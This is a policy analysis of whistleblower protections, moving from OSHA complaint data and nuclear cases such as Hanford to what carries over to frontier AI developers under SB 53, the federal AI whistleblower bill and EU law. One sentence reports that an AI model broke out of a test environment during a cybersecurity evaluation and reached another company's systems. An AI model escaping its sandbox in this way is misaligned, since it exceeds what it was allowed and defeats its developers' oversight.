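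A 2009 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that employees had a favourable outcome in 21 per cent of the complaints closed at OSHA in fiscal 2007, nearly all through settlements. After checking the settlement agreements, GAO thought the true figure might be 19 per cent. When cases went to the Labor Department's judges or its review board, a third or less of the outcomes favoured the employee. These figures are nearly twenty years old and do not separate aviation or nuclear cases.

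Researchers know most about complaints under Sarbanes-Oxley. For *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), Moberly obtained more than 700 case files from the Department of Labor from the statute's first three years. Only 3.6 per cent of employees won at OSHA and 6.5 per cent on appeal, although legal scholars had praised the statute's protections as among the strongest in the world. Mother Jones (2007) reported 13 winners and The D&O Diary counted 361 decided complaints, which is consistent with the OSHA figure.

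Moberly found that most employees lost before anyone decided why they had been punished. In testimony to Congress quoted by Fulcrum Inquiry (2008), he said that judges had rejected over 95 per cent of cases on a legal threshold. These employees had reported the wrong kind of misconduct, told the wrong person, worked for the wrong kind of company or missed the filing deadline, which Congress has since doubled from 90 days to 180. Aviation workers still have only 90 days, and can still lose because AIR21 does not cover their employer.

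Compliance Week reported that when OSHA did consider whether the report had contributed to the punishment, employers won almost 90 per cent of the time. The contributing-factor test is meant to favour employees, so Moberly concluded that OSHA was not applying it properly. The win rate alone cannot prove this, because employers may have settled the strongest claims. But Moberly had also read the decisions, which makes his conclusion more convincing.

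The win rate at OSHA has since fallen to about half of what Moberly found. From 2002 to May 2011, OSHA found merit in 21 Sarbanes-Oxley complaints and dismissed 1,211, according to the Center for Public Integrity (2011). That is a win rate of 1.7 per cent, excluding settlements. The rate for fiscal 2018 to 2023, calculated the same way, was 1.9 per cent.

### How common is retaliation?

To judge how well the law protects whistleblowers, we would also need to know how many of them suffer retaliation. We can't learn this from OSHA's tables, because they include only people who say they suffered it. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) instead used 30 cases drawn at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a campaign group. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries.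 They include those of Barnett and of David Franklin, who exposed the illegal marketing of Neurontin.

Beri and Baker found that 17 of the 30 people in their sample suffered retaliation and could not tell whether three others did, so the true share is between 57 and 67 per cent. Employers unjustly dismissed 20 to 30 per cent, and at least four people received death threats. Reporting harmed the careers of 43 to 57 per cent and helped those of 17 to 30 per cent.

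These percentages describe famous whistleblowers, and may be far from the rate for everyone who reports a problem. A report that leads to a quiet repair rarely becomes famous, so retaliation probably looks more common than it is. Beri and Baker also point out that every report in their sample had some effect. Like the interviews with drug company relators, their study leaves out people whose reports came to nothing, and some of those people may have fared worse. Only four of the 30 sought anonymity, another sign that the sample is unusual, since anonymous whistleblowers rarely become well known. Even if the 30 were a random sample of all whistleblowers, the group is so small that the true rate could be anywhere from about 40 to 80 per cent.

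### What a fall in complaints can mean

Between fiscal 2018 and 2023, aviation cases fell by 27 per cent and nuclear cases by 58 per cent. As with the NRC's allegation figures, the decline alone does not show that employers are retaliating less.

Suppose an industry has 10,000 workers, 2 per cent of them suffer retaliation in a year, and one in ten of those complains. OSHA receives 20 complaints. That number will fall to 10 if retaliation halves, if only one victim in 20 complains, or if plant closures eliminate half the jobs. The first change is an improvement, the second makes the workplace more dangerous, and the third does not reflect how employers behave.

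A smaller workforce can explain only part of the nuclear decline, since fewer than one in ten American reactors closed in those years. In aviation, the pandemic grounded aircraft and probably reduced complaints temporarily. But Congress extended AIR21 to manufacturers' employees in December 2020, and docketed cases rose only from 57 in fiscal 2021 to 64 in 2023. Many of the newly protected workers may not have known about the law. Gary Schaible, the mechanics' union leader, had told OSHA in 2019 that many workers did not know the agency handled retaliation, and that most people who had complained did not recommend the process to others.

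Counting the workers each statute covers would show how much of the decline is due to a smaller workforce. Distinguishing less retaliation from less trust would require an anonymous survey of those workers every few years, asking whether they had reported a danger, suffered retaliation for it, and then complained. Comparing complaints with the reports that the NRC and FAA receive would help a little, but the number of reports also depends on trust.

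OSHA could make its figures more useful without a survey. It collects details of the allegations and, in some cases, of appeals, but releases only totals for each statute, largely because of privacy law. It could probably publish the reasons for dismissals and the typical size of settlements without identifying anyone. An engineer deciding whether to complain could then see whether people like her had lost because they filed late or because OSHA did not believe them.

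## How much did these systems depend on a dedicated regulator?

A dedicated regulator can do five things for a whistleblower. It writes detailed rules, so that an employee can point to a violation, not just a danger. It employs people who can judge whether a technical report is right. It can punish a company for retaliation without waiting for the employee to sue. It controls a licence the company needs, and it sends inspectors. If something else did these jobs equally well, the protection did not depend on the regulator.

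The US nuclear industry offers the closest thing to a controlled comparison. Section 211 protects workers at commercial plants, which the NRC licenses, and employees of the contractors that run the Energy Department's nuclear sites, most of which the NRC does not license. Both groups follow the same complaint procedure, but the Energy Department is both the customer and the main safety regulator at its own sites. GAO calls this arrangement unusual in *Whistleblower Protections Need Strengthening* (2016).

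The department writes nuclear safety rules, employs engineers, can fine its contractors and keeps staff on site. The comparison therefore shows how well these functions work when the agency responsible for them also wants the project finished, but not what would happen with no regulator.

### Walter Tamosaitis at Hanford

The Hanford site in Washington State made plutonium for nuclear weapons for more than forty years. Its underground tanks hold 53 million gallons of radioactive waste, and some have leaked. The Energy Department hired Bechtel to build a plant that would turn the waste into glass, and Bechtel subcontracted part of the work to URS Energy & Construction.

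Walter Tamosaitis, a URS engineer, led a review of 28 technical problems with the plant. By October 2009 only one was still open. It concerned the tanks for mixing the waste, because a poor design might let plutonium collect and start a nuclear chain reaction. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Tamosaitis v. URS Inc* (2014), he wanted until September 2010 to solve the problem. Bechtel wanted to close the issue by June, and missing that date would have put a $6 million fee at risk.

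Bechtel declared the issue closed. Tamosaitis took a list of 50 safety and environmental concerns to a meeting and emailed consultants who he hoped would object. On 1 July 2010 Frank Russo, Bechtel's project director, wrote to a URS manager, "Walt is killing us", according to Seattle Weekly. The next day URS removed Tamosaitis from the project. It put him in a basement office and dismissed him in 2013. By then the Energy Department had halted construction of the building that would contain the tanks, partly because of unresolved questions about mixing.

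Section 211 did eventually help him. He complained to OSHA on 30 July 2010 and sued in federal court after the agency had gone a year without a decision. The trial judge ruled against him, but in November 2014 the Ninth Circuit revived his claim against URS and held that he had a constitutional right to a jury when seeking damages. The law firm Pillsbury noted that the court also rejected the argument that URS had only followed its customer's instructions. In August 2015 URS settled for $4.1 million without admitting wrongdoing.

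He got this money without help from the NRC, but it took five years, and the settlement was smaller than the fee at stake. The fee was Bechtel's, but the lawsuit was against URS, so it did not penalise the company with the strongest reason to want him gone.

### What the Safety Board could do

Two weeks after his removal, Tamosaitis wrote to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, a small federal agency that Congress created in 1988 to advise the Energy Department on safety at its defence sites. The Board investigated whether the project was suppressing safety concerns and left his retaliation claim to others. It interviewed 45 witnesses, some under oath, and examined more than 30,000 pages of documents.

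The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Safety Culture at the Waste Treatment and Immobilization Plant* (2011) found a "chilled atmosphere" at the plant. People on the project already knew about the technical problems Tamosaitis had raised, and the Board was more concerned about what his colleagues had learned from his removal. Several witnesses testified that raising a safety issue which might add cost or delay would damage a person's career, and one senior safety expert expected to be removed next.

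Energy Department managers were part of the problem. To estimate how much radiation an accident could spread beyond the site, engineers need to know how fast radioactive particles settle out of the air. The department told the project to assume 1 centimetre per second. A Bechtel study in July 2009 had found that the right figure for Hanford was between 0.1 and 0.3, which meant more particles would stay in the air long enough to reach the public. In October 2010, an expert witness told a public hearing that the department's figure could not be justified if it was known to understate the danger. Senior department officials reprimanded the witness afterwards.

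The department's own safety office had also reviewed the project and reported that some employees feared retaliation but most did not. The Board, an outside body with its own investigators, reached a different conclusion. Managers had escorted employees to their interviews with the safety office, and the Board had evidence that this could stop people from speaking freely.

But the Board cannot issue regulations or order the department to do anything except report back. It recommended that the Secretary of Energy take direct control of improving the safety culture, find out whether other sites had the same problem, and review how Tamosaitis had been treated. The department accepted that it had to act and produced a plan in December 2011. The Board closed the matter only in July 2019, when it said the department had "adequately addressed the underlying causes", according to Exchange Monitor's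 *Morning Briefing* (2019). The NRC, which could keep the Millstone reactors shut, lifted its order on employee concerns there after less than two and a half years.

### The 2016 audit

GAO's auditors visited three of the Energy Department's largest sites and examined 87 retaliation complaints from ten sites. Workers at these sites had more legal ways to challenge retaliation than employees of commercial plants. Besides Section 211, they could use the department's own complaints programme and, at some companies, a newer scheme for federal contractors. But they lacked an agency willing to punish their employers. In 20 years the department had taken two enforcement actions for retaliation, in 2005 and 2008, and sent one warning letter.

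In 2013 the department decided that it had no power to penalise retaliation against people who raised nuclear safety concerns, because it had set out its position in a policy statement rather than a regulation. It could not explain to GAO why it had thought otherwise in 2005 and 2008.

It did even less about workplaces where people were afraid to speak. At one site, a contractor used a freedom of information request to get records of an employee's dealings with the department's employee concerns programme. It then warned staff at a meeting not to take concerns to the programme, and reports from its employees fell sharply. The official who ran the programme told GAO that he "would not use it" if he had a concern himself. At another site, a subcontractor lost its contract the day after the main contractor received a letter confirming the subcontractor's safety complaint.

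The department also let contractors assess their own workplaces, with surveys that in some cases only about 5 per cent of employees answered. GAO contrasted this with the NRC, which monitors even unproven claims of retaliation and sends chilling effect letters. GAO learned about the NRC's methods from NRC officials and did not test how well they worked, so the evidence on the NRC is weaker.

The department has since changed several of its rules. Since January 2017 it has been able to fine contractors for retaliation over nuclear safety, and its enforcement staff must now check Labor Department complaints every quarter. By GAO's count, it has carried out four of the six recommendations and part of a fifth. These procedural changes do not show whether the department now punishes retaliation more often.

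### What else differs between the two settings

The audit fits the view that workers need an independent regulator, but besides lacking NRC oversight, Hanford's contractors faced different financial pressures from commercial plants. A commercial plant loses money every day it cannot run, whereas Hanford's contractors sold no electricity and earned fees for meeting the department's milestones. The department could have tied those fees to how contractors treated employees who raised concerns, but its contracting officers generally did not penalize contractors for treating such employees badly at the sites GAO visited.

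The government may also pay a contractor's legal bills. The department's inspector general found that the department had reimbursed three whistleblower settlements, totaling more than $1.8 million, without evidence of a proper review. A company that expects the taxpayer to cover a settlement has less reason to avoid one. If commercial plants could pass on their costs this way, Section 211 would probably deter them less too.

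The work also differs. Hanford's plant was the first of its size, and engineers were still designing it during construction, so there was more to disagree about than at a reactor with decades of operating experience. Secrecy at weapons sites may discourage reporting too. But workers were also afraid at some NRC-licensed plants, such as Millstone and Watts Bar. The clearest difference is in how each agency responded once it knew about the fear.

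### Regulators that had the power and did not use it

A dedicated regulator arguably matters less than this comparison suggests. The FAA delegated most of the 737 MAX's certification tasks to Boeing. The FDA let Ranbaxy keep importing drugs from suspect plants for three years after Dinesh Thakur's first letter. The NRC let Davis-Besse run for weeks past the shutdown date NRC staff had proposed. All three agencies had strong powers and were legally separate from the companies they oversaw, but they were slow to use those powers.

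An employee can be worse off with a weak regulator than with none. As in Grace Pierce's case against Ortho, a court may treat the regulator's involvement as a sign that the employee's warning was not so serious, even if the regulator never looked at it properly. Courts can draw the same inference under the False Claims Act when the government knew of a violation and kept paying.

However, the regulator was usually the one that finally stopped the danger in these cases. The FAA grounded the MAX, the FDA blocked Ranbaxy's imports, and the NRC kept Davis-Besse shut for two years. But the agencies often lacked a reason to act sooner. At Southwest Airlines, the FAA proposed a fine only once a House committee was investigating. This suggests that a regulator needs somebody watching it, but not that whistleblowers can do without a regulator.

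### Did the drug lawsuits work without the FDA?

Drug companies have paid billions of dollars in cases that employees started, and no agency had to protect those employees first. David Franklin's suit over Neurontin is the best example, because the prospect of a reward gave him a reason to persist for years.

But his case depended on the FDA's rules, because the company's wrongdoing was promoting uses that the agency had not approved. If the FDA had never defined the approved use, the company could have argued that it was only offering doctors advice.

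The manufacturing cases relied on the FDA even more. Cheryl Eckard's case concerned drugs that GlaxoSmithKline had made in breach of FDA standards, and Thakur's concerned false data that Ranbaxy had given the agency. Both went to the FDA before they sued, and Thakur had been writing to it for 20 months by then.

In suits over prices, by contrast, a relator can win without any safety rule, because a company that overcharges Medicaid commits fraud whatever the FDA thinks of its drug. These suits show that private enforcement can work without a safety regulator, but mainly where the government loses money.

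A government that buys a product can also write safety requirements into the contract. Suppose the Department of Veterans Affairs buys a drug on condition that the maker tests every batch for sterility. If the maker skips the tests and bills for the drug, it has made a false claim, even if no FDA rule requires the tests. The whistleblower in the Omnicare case lost because there was no such condition. Contract terms like these could replace some of a regulator's rules, but only for products the government buys, and only if its officials know which tests to ask for.

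### What had a substitute

| What the regulator supplies | What else supplied it | Where the substitute fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Rules that make a danger a violation | Laws that protect reports of a "substantial and specific danger"; conditions in government contracts | The laws protect the employee but do not tell the company what to fix; the contracts bind only suppliers |
| Staff who can judge a technical report | The Safety Board | It could only advise |
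| Punishment without a lawsuit by the employee | Energy Department penalties; federal prosecution for fraud | The department rarely used its penalties; prosecutors dealt with the fraud, not the retaliation |
| A licence the company needs | The Energy Department's control over contracts and fees | At Hanford, the fee rewarded meeting the deadline |
| Inspection on site | Energy Department staff; the Safety Board; outside consultants | Department staff answered to the customer; at Millstone, the NRC had to order the company to let consultants in |

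Technical judgement is the easiest of the five to separate from the power to license. The Safety Board understood the engineering and got people to testify without the power to shut anything down. The first row matters too, because Congress can protect employees who report a danger even if no agency has written a rule about it. It has already done so for federal employees and the staff of federal contractors.

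The power to license is the hardest part of a regulator's role to replace. Tamosaitis and Eckard both received large sums without a licensing authority deciding their cases, so compensating an employee depends much less on a regulator than correcting the danger does. To correct the danger, somebody has to be able to stop the work. At Hanford, the department that wanted the plant built held that power, so the Board was left to argue for change for eight years.

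### Reactors authorised outside NRC licensing

The Energy Department's role is growing. Executive Order 14301, issued in May 2025, directed it to authorise at least three experimental reactors outside the national laboratories, with the goal of starting them up by 4 July 2026. The department chose 11 projects in August 2025, according to World Nuclear News' *US test reactors achieve milestones* (2026). Valar Atomics' reactor in Utah started up in June 2026, the first to run under the department's authority outside the laboratories, according to Breakthrough Journal's *From Paper to Real-Life Reactors*. Others started up at Idaho National Laboratory, and Oklo's test reactor in Texas followed by August 2026.

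These reactors raise the same question again, because private companies are building commercial designs under the supervision of a regulator that is also a customer. The Department of Energy's *Authorization Pathway for Nuclear Facilities* (2025) lets a company negotiate which requirements apply and propose alternatives to them. The department must decide exemption requests within 14 days. An engineer may therefore need to read the company's agreement with the department to find out whether a danger is also a violation.

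The department also cut about 750 pages from the rules, two-thirds of the total, and shared the new version with ten companies before the public knew it existed, according to NPR's *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public* (2026). The department said it had maintained safety and security standards. The Union of Concerned Scientists called the changes "a massive experiment in the deregulation of novel, untested nuclear facilities". Breakthrough Journal defends the programme on the grounds that companies should find faults in small test reactors before they build expensive commercial ones. That is a sensible aim, and many of the first reactors ran at little or no power, which limits the harm an accident could do. But the companies' own employees are the people most likely to notice those faults.

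An employee can report a concern to her company or to the Energy Department, whose employee concerns programme accepts reports from contractors' staff. The department's worker-safety regulations also require contractors to provide a way to report concerns without fear of retaliation. In January 2026 the department proposed to state clearly that those regulations cover any operation it authorises, including on private land, according to Nuclear News' *DOE looks to streamline worker safety and health regs* (2026). The same proposal would make a detailed appendix of safety requirements optional for companies working under the department's nuclear energy office, according to AIHA's *DOE Proposes Changes to Worker Health, Safety Regulations* (2026). Section 211 covers the department's contractors if the department has agreed to indemnify them for nuclear accidents, so an employee's right to complain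 to OSHA may depend on whether her employer's contract includes that indemnity.

The official who receives her concern will work for the Department of Energy, which chose the project and set its deadline. The department has a separate oversight office that is not responsible for running projects, but if that office and the managers it inspects disagree about a finding, the dispute can go up to the Deputy Secretary, according to the department's *Independent Oversight Program* (2025). The Secretary decides whether a new reactor may start.

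NRC staff on loan to the Energy Department raise unresolved technical concerns through that department's procedure rather than the NRC's process for differing opinions, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance. They may be able to raise them again when the company applies to the NRC for a commercial licence.

Engineers may find it harder to get a hearing once a reactor design reaches commercial licensing. On 22 October 2026 the NRC finalised a rule that lets applicants for commercial licences rely on data from reactors authorised by the Energy Department or the Department of War (Patel, 2026, *NRC Finalizes Rule Allowing Reactor Applicants to Use DOE, DOW Demonstration Data*). When the NRC proposed the rule in April, one of its directors said the agency would "build on that work, not repeat it" (NRC, 2026). Applicants must still show that the earlier data meets NRC requirements. But if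 an engineer keeps quiet about a fault in a test reactor, the NRC may be less likely to find it in the commercial version.

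## What carries over to AI developers, which no agency licenses?

As of December 2026, no US agency has to approve a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models) before its developer releases it. An employee who thinks such a model is dangerous has no equivalent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to report it to, and often the developer has broken no rule. Still, several public bodies do some of a regulator's work, and lawmakers have begun to write whistleblower protections for employees of AI companies.

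### Oversight without a licence

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier developers", companies that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. They must report certain serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The state does not decide how safe a model has to be. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for legislators, *SB 53* (2025), calls the approach "very light-touch".

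Federal review of AI models is voluntary. In May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) access to unreleased models for testing, as OpenAI and Anthropic had done since 2024 (Lau and Frame, 2026, *May 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In June, President Trump signed an order asking developers to submit models up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners".

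That month the administration also showed that it could take a model off the market without a licensing law. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reported that it imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to remove public access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and rescinded the controls at the end of June. Members of Congress from both parties asked what the legal basis was. For a few weeks the Commerce Department had much of the leverage of a licensing authority. But an Anthropic employee had no standard to cite like the rules an aircraft inspector can check a bolt against.

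The European Union comes closest to having a regulator. Its AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", though it does not require approval before release. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to demand information, test a model, order it off the EU market, and fine the provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

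### A dangerous model that breaks no American law

Suppose a researcher in San Francisco tests her company's next model for cyber risks. She finds that, with a little coaxing, it can effectively help a user with modest skills shut down hospital computer systems. Her manager thinks the safeguards are good enough, and the company keeps to its release date. The company has followed its published safety framework, and her result doesn't exceed any limit in it. She writes to the California Attorney General, and three weeks later the company fires her.

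California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects employees in every industry who report to the government, to a manager, or to a colleague with authority to investigate. But the employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that her information discloses a violation of a law or regulation, according to the text in Legalfina's *Section § 1101*. The researcher has found a danger but no violation, so the statute does not protect her. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, from the think tank LawAI (the Institute for Law and AI), points out that in Illinois she would need only a good-faith belief that the company's activity posed a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. It also notes that most frontier developers have their headquarters in California.

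Her position would be much better if the company's framework had promised not to release a model with this ability. SB 53 makes it unlawful for a large developer to break its own framework, or to make materially false statements about it, so any employee could report the broken promise under section 1102.5. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counts this wider range of reportable problems as the law's major success. The company's promises take the place of the detailed rules a regulator would write. But the company can write a framework so vague that employees have little to report, and it can weaken its promises later if it publishes a justification within 30 days.

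### SB 53's test for danger

SB 53 also protects some reports of danger where nobody has broken a law, but only if they come from a "covered employee", someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The researcher probably qualifies because she tests for cyber risk, but an engineer who finds the same result while making the model run faster probably does not. LawAI thinks courts may have to settle whether the phrase covers a large share of a company's staff or only part of its safety team. Contractors have no protection, although developers often hire them to test models for safety. The legislature removed them from the bill to meet opponents' objections, according to the Assembly committee.

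The danger must also result from a "catastrophic risk". Under the definition in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, this is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
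- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, with no meaningful human oversight
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

An attack on hospitals could well kill more than 50 people, but in the researcher's case a person would be directing it, so it falls outside the definition regardless of how many patients die. SB 53 therefore doesn't protect her either. She would probably have had a claim if the model had launched such attacks on its own or had helped to make a biological weapon.

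The casualty threshold produces odd results. A one-in-a-thousand chance of 10,000 deaths could qualify, while 40 near-certain deaths could not, even though their expected toll is four times as high. In 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An employee who had foreseen this could have pointed to a model evading control, but for her warning to qualify, she would also have needed reason to expect mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage.

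SB 53 gives strong remedies to the people it covers, and it uses the contributing-factor test. According to the text on FindLaw, a judge can grant temporary relief once there is reasonable cause to believe that the company retaliated. The judge must consider the chilling effect on colleagues, and the relief need not wait for an appeal. Because the order comes from a court, it avoids the doubt over whether anyone can enforce OSHA's preliminary reinstatement orders in aviation.

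Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, give each person who reports a concern monthly updates, and share reports every quarter with officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. This exception partly deals with the fault in Boeing's Speak Up system, but it doesn't cover managers below officer level. LawAI warns that companies could probably work out who had made a report, especially if few employees are allowed to use the channel.

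Even a protected report may change nothing. LawAI observes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene if the company has broken no law, so the researcher could keep her job and the release could still go ahead.

### The same case under the federal bill and EU law

The US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Congress had not passed by early November 2026, would probably protect her. It covers breaches of federal law involving AI, and also any failure "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. It sets no minimum number of deaths and applies regardless of who directs the attack. Former employees and independent contractors would have the same rights as current staff. All of them could report to a manager, a law enforcement or regulatory agency, or a member of Congress.

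The company could argue that the words "failure to appropriately respond" don't protect the researcher's first warning to her manager, because nobody had yet failed to respond. A judge might well reject this argument, but the first warning is the most useful one, so the bill should clearly protect it. The Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers federal employees, avoids the problem by protecting reports of the danger itself.

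If the researcher worked in the company's Paris office, her report could reveal a violation of EU law, because the AI Act requires the company to reduce systemic risks, and the Act's code of practice counts offensive cyber capabilities among them. Since August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act. It protects contractors as well as employees, and it requires the employer to prove that a dismissal was for reasons other than the report. Unlike the California laws and the federal bill, it also protects someone who goes public because the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent.

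In November 2025 the AI Office opened an online tool for reporting suspected breaches. People can use it anonymously, and officials can send them questions without learning their identities. If the company offers its model in Europe, the researcher could use the tool from San Francisco to warn officials with power over that model. The Directive would probably not save her job, since American law governs her employment.

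### AIR21 with a way into court

The federal bill borrows AIR21's complaint procedure and its contributing-factor test, and adds a route to court that aviation workers lack. If the Department of Labor has not issued a final decision within 180 days of an employee's complaint, and she did not cause the delay in bad faith, she could take the case to a federal district court and have a jury trial. Nuclear workers must wait a year before they can go to court. She could also recover double her lost pay, and no contract could force her into arbitration first.

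An employee could lose her claim by relying on the six-year period described in Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). In the bill, that limit applies only to the court action, which she must also file within three years of learning the relevant facts. Before going to court, she must complain to the Department of Labor. The bill sets no separate deadline for that complaint and adopts AIR21's rules, which allow 90 days. Congress could prevent this by writing a 180-day deadline into the bill, as it did in the law for nuclear workers.

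A more important difference for safety is that the FAA is notified of every complaint under AIR21, while the AI bill requires notice only to the employer and anyone else named in the complaint, not to any safety agency. The bill also gives nobody a duty to find out whether the model is dangerous.

The bill also covers far more than AI developers, because its definition of "employer" includes almost any business. A bank employee who reports that a lending algorithm breaks federal law could use it, for example. OSHA, whose whistleblower staff has been shrinking, could face many more complaints. The right to move a complaint to court after 180 days would then matter a good deal, at least to employees who can afford a lawyer.

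### Where the bill stands

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The US Senate referred it to its health and labour committee. Twenty-two groups later wrote to that committee's chairman in support, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

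In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) judged the amendment the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. In late September Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500.

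Two days earlier, Democrats had won majorities in both chambers, beginning in January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes negotiations over the defence bill as still going on at the start of December, with much of the attention on chip exports to China. If the protections are not in that bill and do not pass separately before the current Congress ends, the sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the next Congress. Half of the sponsors are Democrats, so a new attempt would have a fair chance.

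Broader AI bills compete with this one. In June Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which also includes whistleblower protections. The largest developers would have to undergo outside audits twice a year and report critical incidents to federal regulators, and could be fined up to $1 million a day. Employees would then have many more potential violations to report. But the draft would also override state laws on model development for three years, which could weaken SB 53. By November, Trahan was reworking another bill with Obernolte, the FRONTIER Act, so that it would override only less strict state laws, but he had not agreed to the changes.

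### Which features need a licensing authority?

| Feature | Precedent | What it needs | AI developers in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributing-factor test | Section 211, AIR21 | A statute | California law; the federal bill |
| Void gag clauses | NRC rule | A statute or rule | California law; EU law; the federal bill |
| Contractor coverage | Section 211, AIR21 | A statute | EU law; the federal bill; not SB 53 |
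| Confidential reporting to a third party | NASA | A host that people trust | No official scheme |
| Technical intake of reports | NRC, FAA | An agency with experts | The EU's AI Office; CAISI has experts but no such duty |
| Fines for retaliation | NRC | An agency that can impose penalties | Up to $10,000 in California |
| Ordered oversight before restart | Millstone | Power to keep the product off the market | No settled US power; the EU can withdraw a model |

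Congress or a state could adopt the first three without creating an agency. The burden of proof matters because an employer's motives are hard to establish from outside. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections had nothing to do with the firing. If a statute protected her reports, and she showed they had contributed to her dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have fired her anyway.

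Gag clauses first drew Congress's attention to the issue. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after the press reported on its agreements. SB 53 now forbids contracts that stop covered employees from making protected reports, and the federal bill would prevent employees from signing away their rights. It isn't clear that either would have helped Kokotajlo, because he wanted to warn the public and both cover reports to managers and public authorities.

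A confidential reporting system like NASA's would not need a licensing authority to run it, but aviation's system benefits from having one. Pilots report their own mistakes partly because the FAA will then waive a penalty. AI researchers have no licence to lose, so whoever runs the system would have to offer them something else, such as an expert opinion on whether a concern is justified. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit founded by Karl Koch, already runs a small service like this, which lets insiders ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information.

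Someone in government still has to judge the technical claim. In the invented case, the Attorney General's lawyers would need someone who could repeat the hospital test. CAISI is the obvious candidate, since it has specialists and early access to several companies' models. But companies give that access voluntarily, and they might share less with an agency that also collects accusations from their staff. A legal right to examine models would remove this problem without requiring a licence.

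An agency with the power to fine developers can do so without licensing them, but California's $10,000 fine for retaliating against a whistleblower is tiny. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much in less than eleven minutes. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for other violations, so the state can punish a missing safety report far more heavily than the dismissal of the person who pointed it out.

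The outside oversight at Millstone is the hardest feature to copy. Northeast Utilities accepted it because its reactors could not run until the NRC was satisfied. An AI developer under a similar order would keep selling its model unless the agency could suspend sales. The EU could use its power to withdraw a model to make sales depend on accepting oversight. The export controls of June 2026 had enough force, but the administration used them without published criteria, and nothing tied their removal to how Anthropic treated its employees.

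### Who should receive the reports?

LawAI sees whistleblower laws as a cheap way for the government to gather information. It wants a designated office or hotline, protection for contractors and outside testers, and a test based on "substantial and specific" danger. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch support the federal bill for similar reasons, but think it should be strengthened to address the particular pressures AI insiders face. Koch's organisation has also campaigned for AI companies to publish their internal whistleblowing policies, which would let outsiders compare them before anything goes wrong.

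Beri and Baker offer their 30 cases from other industries as lessons for an AI whistleblower office. Such an office could give frightened employees an obvious place to go. But if it could only pass reports on, it would be even weaker than the Safety Board at Hanford, which could investigate and advise.

Companies reasonably worry about trade secrets. LawAI warns that a law protecting every disclosure would let a firm obtain a rival's model by hiring someone who had access to it. Since 2016 federal law has allowed employees to give trade secrets to officials in confidence, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This leaves a gap in the federal bill, which protects only "lawful" acts. If the researcher's test results are a trade secret and the company has broken no law, its lawyers could argue that sending them to an agency was unlawful and therefore unprotected. Congress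 could close the gap by extending the trade-secret exemption to reports of danger.

The report itself may also be dangerous. The researcher's best evidence is a working method for attacking hospitals, which she should not leave on a general hotline. LawAI suggests limiting protection, if necessary, to reports made to an office that can handle them securely. But the FAA inspectors who oversaw Southwest had to go to Congress when their managers at the FAA would not act. It would be safer to keep Congress as a permitted recipient and give it a secure way to receive such material.

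Employers can also object that "substantial and specific danger" is too vague for a technology whose risks are largely forecasts. Sayidali and colleagues reply that federal employees have relied on the phrase for decades and that courts have not required a catastrophe. Those precedents help less where specialists disagree about whether the danger exists, as they did over Grace Pierce's saccharin formula. A judge would have to decide whether a researcher's belief about an untested model was reasonable, with few past accidents to go by. The phrase would determine only whether the company may punish the researcher. If the judge is too generous, the company has to compensate or reinstate an employee who was wrong, but can still release the model.
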